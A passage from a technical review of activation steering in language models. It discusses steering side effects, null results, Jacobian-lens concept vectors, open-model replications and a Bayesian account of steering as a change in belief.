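Cox and colleagues argue that the 47 coherent arguments count against a general breakdown, because the model had to choose false premises that would support its answer. That seems right, but the ability to reason from a premise to an answer also lets a model find a premise for an answer it was already likely to give, so a fitting explanation is weak evidence that the model inferred its answer from the steered concept.

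The experiment by Cox and colleagues does not show how the vector changed the answers. They steered at every token the model wrote, including the final answer, so part of the effect may be a direct push towards that answer. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. One could also copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered model's reply. If the unsteered model then gives the target answer, the written reasoning is enough to explain it.

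The researchers did run a related check without steering, in which they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need their written reasoning. Yet when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. A model can therefore settle on an answer early and still follow a bad argument in its own reply.

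### Side effects on the text

Steering also changes aspects of a reply unrelated to the intended concept. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters using vectors for 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A judge model scored steered and unsteered replies on 15 features, including formality, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Ambiguity rose significantly in 94% of its tests, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%.

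These changes can cause false passes or false failures. A lenient judge could count an ambiguous reply that mentions both Tuesday and Friday as a success. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen but shallower in Llama and Gemma, so steering could help one model with a two-step question and hinder another, whatever the vector represents. Perplexity, a common check for damage, would miss most of these changes because its correlation with the 15 features never exceeded 0.38.

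The judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most of the features. The test compared steered text only with unsteered text, so random vectors might cause many of the same changes.

Adarsh and colleagues also developed a partial remedy that could serve as a control. They added a second vector to return an affected feature to its unsteered level. This worked in 78% of cases across six features, and the original steering effect kept its direction in about 93% of those successes. If a steered model still recommends Tuesday after its depth of reasoning has been corrected this way, the change in depth is probably not the cause. The correction restored lost depth only 63% of the time, compared with 96% for removing added depth, so it is less suitable for models whose reasoning has become shallower.

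At high strengths, the text breaks down altogether. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength α grows, the logits of a standard transformer approach

W · norm(v)

where norm is the model's final rescaling. The original activation and the contributions of later layers stay bounded while αv keeps growing, so after rescaling only the direction of v remains. The model then ignores the prompt and writes the words that the vector itself promotes. In their experiments, a very strong vector for joy made "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" some of the likeliest next words. A test that asks the model to name the concept could succeed at this strength, while any question that needs reasoning would fail.

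They prove that in their simplified model, the average prediction error grows with α² when the steering strength α is small, so doubling α roughly quadruples the added error. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero in real models, which is a good reason to use no more strength than the effect requires.

A damaged model can even appear to pass by guessing. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, random perpendicular vectors at high strengths changed about half of the yes-or-no answers, as expected if the models were guessing. On the 40 two-option questions in the earlier invented test, guessing would give about 20 target answers, close to the steered model's 22. The random vector gave only 4, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for the 22 if the random vector disturbed the model as much as the steering vector did. Questions with four or five options would make guessing easier to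 distinguish from successful steering.

### The same vector later in a conversation

Most tests add a vector to a single short message, but the effect may not last through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B using prewritten dialogues presented as its own conversations. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In another, it discusses whether it is conscious.

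They found a direction in the model's activations, just before it answered a factual question, that predicted whether it would say "Yes" or "No". In an empty conversation, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely, as intended. When they asked the same questions about chakras after the chakras dialogue, the same steering made "No" more likely. Steering had similar effects before and after the dialogue about consciousness.

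The chakras dialogue also lowered the model's unsteered accuracy, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. In support, they found that its representation of the facts alternated when it played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness. However, they don't establish the mechanism, and the steering comparison covers only two dialogues.

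Averaging results across contexts can hide a real effect if its direction reverses between them. If steering shifts the log-odds towards "Tuesday" by 1.5 in a new conversation and by −1.5 after a long one, the average is zero, though the vector has a strong effect in both. So researchers should report results separately for each context. A vector that passes the test in a short message also needs a new test before anyone relies on it in a long conversation.

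### What can a null result mean?

If steering doesn't change the answer, the model may not use the concept for that question, as when it can do a task without the swapped representation. But there are other explanations, and each needs a different check.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | State the concept in the prompt | The model still doesn't give the target answer |
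| Poor vector | Compare the activation differences used to build it | They point in conflicting directions |
| Weak dose | Record the answers' logits at several strengths | The target gains steadily but remains behind |
| Wrong layer | Repeat the test at other layers, using tuning items | The effect appears at another layer |
| Unused representation | At the steered positions, copy in the complete activations from a run where the concept holds | The answer stays the same at every layer |

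The check for missing knowledge should come first because it needs no steering. Lampinen and colleagues had to leave Qwen3 14B out of their longer conversation tests because it did little better than chance even in an empty conversation. It scored 52.2% on questions about consciousness, where guessing would give 50%, so no result after a dialogue could have shown that the dialogue had changed its answers.

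A researcher can also assess a vector before using it. Braun studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. For a steering vector v and activation differences d_i, one for each pair of training examples, the agreement is

agreement = average of cos(d_i, v)

Higher agreement and clearer separation between positive and negative examples along the vector each predicted more reliable steering. However, Braun found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors with distinct directions but similar performance, so two good vectors for the same behaviour needn't be similar. Low agreement may also mean that no single direction represents the behaviour well, in which case collecting more examples won't help much.

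Weak steering may move the logits without changing any answers. Adarsh and colleagues fit a line to the gap between two answers' logits at several steering strengths and use its slope as a measure of steerability. A clear slope towards the target suggests that somewhat stronger steering might work. If the gap stays flat until the text becomes incoherent, the strength is probably not the problem.

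Adarsh and colleagues pick the layer where this same slope is steepest on a validation set. They note that the best layer for a behaviour may differ from the best layer for a feature such as formality. A layer that works for one concept may therefore produce a misleading null result for another.

When steering has little effect, the hardest explanation to establish is that the model doesn't use the representation. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, and could predict its answers about anachronisms well before it began to reason. But steering along the predictive direction changed hardly any more answers than steering along random perpendicular vectors. They suggest that the model relies more on its written reasoning than on the answer it represents beforehand. However, they chose the layer where prediction was most accurate, not the one where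 steering was strongest, so they may also have steered at the wrong layer. Copying in complete activations would help to distinguish between these explanations. If that also fails to change the output, the model probably isn't using what it represents at those positions.

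## Can a direction tied to a word still carry meaning?

The vectors used to change spider to ant came from the Jacobian lens, which finds vectors by how much they raise a word's probability, either immediately or later in the text. Some of the best evidence for semantic uptake therefore comes from vectors defined by their effect on word probabilities. A sceptic could argue that this is enough to conclude that steering with them is word insertion.

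The sceptic thinks a vector that makes "ant" more likely is only an instruction to say "ant", and that any other effects come from the words that often appear near "ant" in ordinary text. An instruction to say a word differs from a premise to act on. If an actor is handed a note that reads "Say 'fire'", he says the word and stays on stage. If the note reads "There's a fire", he leaves the theatre and may say nothing.

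Different parts of a model could use the same vector in different ways. One part could turn it into the word "ant" while another uses it to look up a number of legs. A direction could therefore both make the model say a word and carry the word's meaning, though real models might not work this way.

Neel Nanda gives reasons to expect that a direction tied to a word also carries meaning, in one of the invited commentaries on the Claude experiments (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball and Chicago before it is clear which will be relevant. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept in one direction that they can all read. Saying the word is one of those uses, so the direction also makes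 the model more likely to say it. Nanda expects exceptions where only one part of the model writes a concept and only one other part reads it, because those two could share a direction that no other part uses.

### Splitting a concept's vector in two

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a concept's effect comes from directions tied to words. They first built concept vectors without the lens. They asked Claude to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector g into two parts:

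g = (c_1 v_1 + … + c_k v_k) + r, with every c_i ≥ 0

Each v_i is the lens vector for one token, and r is the remainder. The number of tokens, k, has to be small, or the lens vectors could reproduce almost anything and leave no remainder. With k = 16, the word-indexed part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance.

In the first test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped the item for another, using one part of the vectors at a time. In the second test, which used 90 two-hop prompts, they built a vector for each hidden concept, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. In this test, k was 25, and the word-indexed part typically held 10% to 15% of the variance.

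| What the researchers swapped | Named item: target in the top five | Two-hop prompt: target answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Word-indexed part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-indexed coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The sceptic would predict the results for named items, since the model has to name a word in that test and the lens selects vectors that make words more likely. The test also favours the word-indexed part because the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. Variance scales with the square of length, so this part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The results therefore compare the effects of the parts at equal length and don't measure how much each contributes in an unedited activation.

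The two-hop results are harder for the sceptic to explain, because the answer isn't the concept's own word. Averaging over different questions also makes it less likely that the China vector contains much of any one answer, such as "Beijing". Yet the word-indexed part changed more than twice as many answers as the much larger remainder.

Holding the word-indexed coordinates at their values from an unedited run removed most of the remainder's effect, which fell from 28% to 6%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept back in word-indexed form. But fixing those coordinates also keeps the old concept in place, so the model holds conflicting information about the country, and the word-indexed part may simply override the remainder. The result therefore shows that the word-indexed part usually determines the output when the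 two conflict, but not that the remainder has no content of its own.

They also removed content tied to words that the model had produced itself. At each token position, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active lens vectors, except any whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so the deletion didn't simply suppress the word the model was about to write. Over the widest range of layers, two-hop accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that the deleted vectors had been holding intermediate results. But harder tasks may also be easier to disrupt, no matter what is deleted.

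### When does an injected concept reach the text?

If a vector simply boosts a word, the word should become more likely throughout a reply. In the experiment on injected thoughts, Gurnee and colleagues began the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. When they injected the vector for "lightning", the word appeared only when the model named the thought. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant".

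With the vector added at every token of the user's message, the model named the injected concept in most trials across 100 concepts. The vector seems to act as stored content that the model retrieves when a question requires it. The word-indexed part of an ordinary concept vector worked nearly as well, but the remainder rarely led the model to report the concept, even at several times the strength.

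This is good evidence against an unconditional word boost, but a boost that depends on context could still explain the result. The word "lightning" would have fit in few places before the final blank, which could take almost any noun. A useful control would be an earlier blank that could take any noun but didn't ask about the thought, such as "My word of the day is". The experiment also measures only whether the model mentions the concept, not whether it infers anything from it.

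Dehaene and colleagues describe a test that separates the two roles better. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the researchers asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When they removed the vector for "France" at late layers, "France" became less likely under both instructions, as expected if the vector boosts the word.

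Removing the lens vector for "France" at earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was told to avoid France, it failed about five times as often. If the vector only made "France" more likely, removing it should have made the word less likely. At those layers, the model apparently needs the vector to work out which word to avoid. The vector still makes "France" more likely on average across contexts, so the same direction can promote a word in general and help the model avoid it in a particular task. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the two hypotheses are compatible, although it comes from one kind of task.

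### What does a search through words miss?

The lens finds only concepts that match a single token. In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two co-authors point out that tokens match concepts poorly. A vocabulary may contain "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" as separate tokens but have none for "sheepdog", and no token distinguishes a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on. The lens vectors may therefore only approximate the representations that the model reasons with. If so, the remainder in the split may include meaning that no small set of tokens can express.

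As the line-break task showed, the model can also use information for which the lens shows no word. Gurnee and colleagues saw this again when they gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next and asked it to predict the next word. Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they instead asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

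Butlin and his co-authors also worry about selection. The lens picks vectors that have large effects on later text, so it may be unsurprising that they influence many computations. This is a fair objection to treating their broad influence as evidence of one shared store of concepts. It weakens the case for uptake less, because this selection may explain why a swap changes the answer, but not why the new answer is correct for an ant.

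Gong and colleagues extended the method to concepts of several tokens. When a prompt implies a black hole, the Jacobian lens may show only "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. To get a vector for the whole phrase, they told a model to remember the concept, then gave it an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. They averaged the activations over that sentence and subtracted the part common to all concepts. The vector therefore comes from positions in the text where the model isn't about to write "black hole".

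One test of the method used 500 words that are normally one token each, split into pieces such as "air" and "port". In five models, the resulting vector was closest to the original word's lens vector in at least 98% of cases. Using the lens vectors for the pieces succeeded in at most 67% of cases. So the models represent the whole word as more than the sum of its pieces. Swapping the multi-token vectors also moved answers towards those that fit the new concept.

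These vectors still depend partly on the lens because Gong and colleagues used it to choose the weights for their averages and to convert vectors from one layer to another. Their results therefore don't fully answer the objection that the method defines concepts by their effects on words. The readout also missed many concepts, with the right one reaching the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a variant called R-lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the rate rose to 80–99%, depending on the model and lens, so most failures came from not having the right phrase to test.

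### Do the results hold in open models?

Nanda and two of his students ran their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. They replicated the multilingual results but found weaker evidence on hidden concepts. Swapping the hidden concept changed some answers, but swapping the answers directly always worked better. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says may be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model.

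Nanda suspects the two-hop questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then reach "Paris" by adding "something French" to "a capital", without first identifying the country and then recalling its capital. Swapping France for China would change the answer because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap. He considers this explanation unlikely for Claude, mainly because the concept swap takes effect at earlier layers than the answer swap. However, that comparison has the weakness described earlier.

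Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the method, includes a smaller check on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" was the lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. This shows that the lens can detect the hidden concept in a small open model. The article doesn't include a swap on Gemma, so it gives no evidence that the model used the concept to reach its answer.

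Nanda's group also found an effect that would be hard to explain as a word boost. When Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Without steering, Qwen identified "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. When the researchers steered it away from those tokens, its response described the nutritional benefits of eggs instead. Making a Chinese phrase less likely has no obvious connection with missing a pun.

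But the published replies are hand-picked, and the researchers used the strongest steering that left the text coherent. Steering this strong may have impaired the model's grasp of wordplay in some other way. Deleting the directions instead of steering against them had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary.

### Steering as a change in belief

If steering changes what the model takes to be true, it should be possible to predict how far each consequence will move. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues provide most of what such a prediction needs. They treat the model as assigning a probability π to a concept, such as having a certain personality. Bayes' rule says that the log-odds of a concept equal its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. In their account, examples in the prompt add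 evidence, while steering changes the prior. With steering strength α and N examples, the log-odds become

log[π / (1 − π)] = b + aα + γN^k

where b is the log-odds before any steering or examples, and a, γ and k are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The term aα doesn't depend on the prompt, so a given amount of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds every time.

Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the probability of an answer depends on which concepts the model considers likely. This makes it possible to derive a prediction for unmentioned consequences, which they don't do themselves. Let q_1 be the probability of an answer if the concept holds and q_0 its probability if it doesn't. Then

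p(answer) = q_1 π + q_0 (1 − π) = q_0 + (q_1 − q_0) π

Steering therefore changes an answer only to the extent that the answer depends on the concept. In the travel example, suppose, using invented figures, that steering raises the model's probability that the user is poor from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. Each step adds about 2.2 to the log-odds.

| Answer | If poor | If not poor | Belief 10% | Belief 50% | Belief 90% |
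|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" for the journey | 80% | 15% | 21.5% | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| "Yes" to packing lunch | 50% | 30% | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| "Tuesday" for the dentist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The journey answer rises by 26 percentage points at each step and the lunch answer by 8, so the ratio between the two increases stays the same. The dentist answer doesn't change. "Tuesday" can't exceed 80% for the journey, however strong the steering is.

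If steering instead boosted the words directly, the log-odds between "Tuesday" and "Friday" would change in a straight line as α increased, with no ceiling at 80%. The size of the effect would depend on how well the vector aligned with the two words, not on whether money mattered to the question, so the dentist answer could move as much as the travel answer.

The Bayesian account also predicts that the concept's own words will become more likely. The word "budget" has its own q_1 and q_0, like any other output, and is more likely when the model represents the user as poor. An increase in the concept's words is therefore not evidence against uptake.

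The experiments in the paper don't test these predictions. Bigelow and colleagues mainly asked the model whether it would say a given statement, such as one expressing a psychopathic attitude. They treated the probability of the answer matching the personality as the model's belief in that personality. This in effect sets q_1 to 1 and q_0 to 0, so the questions can't show whether an answer's probability stops at a lower ceiling or whether the probabilities of different consequences change in the right proportions. They made the same assumption in a further experiment, in which the model learned to swap the labels for positive and negative sentiment.

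Within those limits, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general boost to either word can't explain the results. But the vectors also came from questions with "Yes" or "No" answers, and agreeing with a description of a personality is closer to restating the concept than to inferring something from it.

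To derive the formula's constant shift, Bigelow and colleagues also assume that a linear classifier can read the model's belief from its activation. Adding a vector along the classifier's direction changes the classifier's log-odds by a fixed amount in any model, even one whose later layers don't use that direction, so only the model's behaviour can show that its belief has changed. At high steering strengths, the answers moved back towards 50% instead of towards certainty, so the account holds only over a limited range.

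A direct test would use several consequences that share no words with the concept. Stating in one prompt that the user is short of money, and in another that the user is not, would give estimates of q_1 and q_0 for each question. Rearranging the formula then gives the belief implied by each answer:

π = (p(answer) − q_0) / (q_1 − q_0)

At any one steering strength, the model's answers to every question should imply the same level of belief, within sampling error. If its answers implied 70% on the travel question, 20% on the lunch question and 95% on a question about the user's finances, the vector would be doing something other than changing a single belief.
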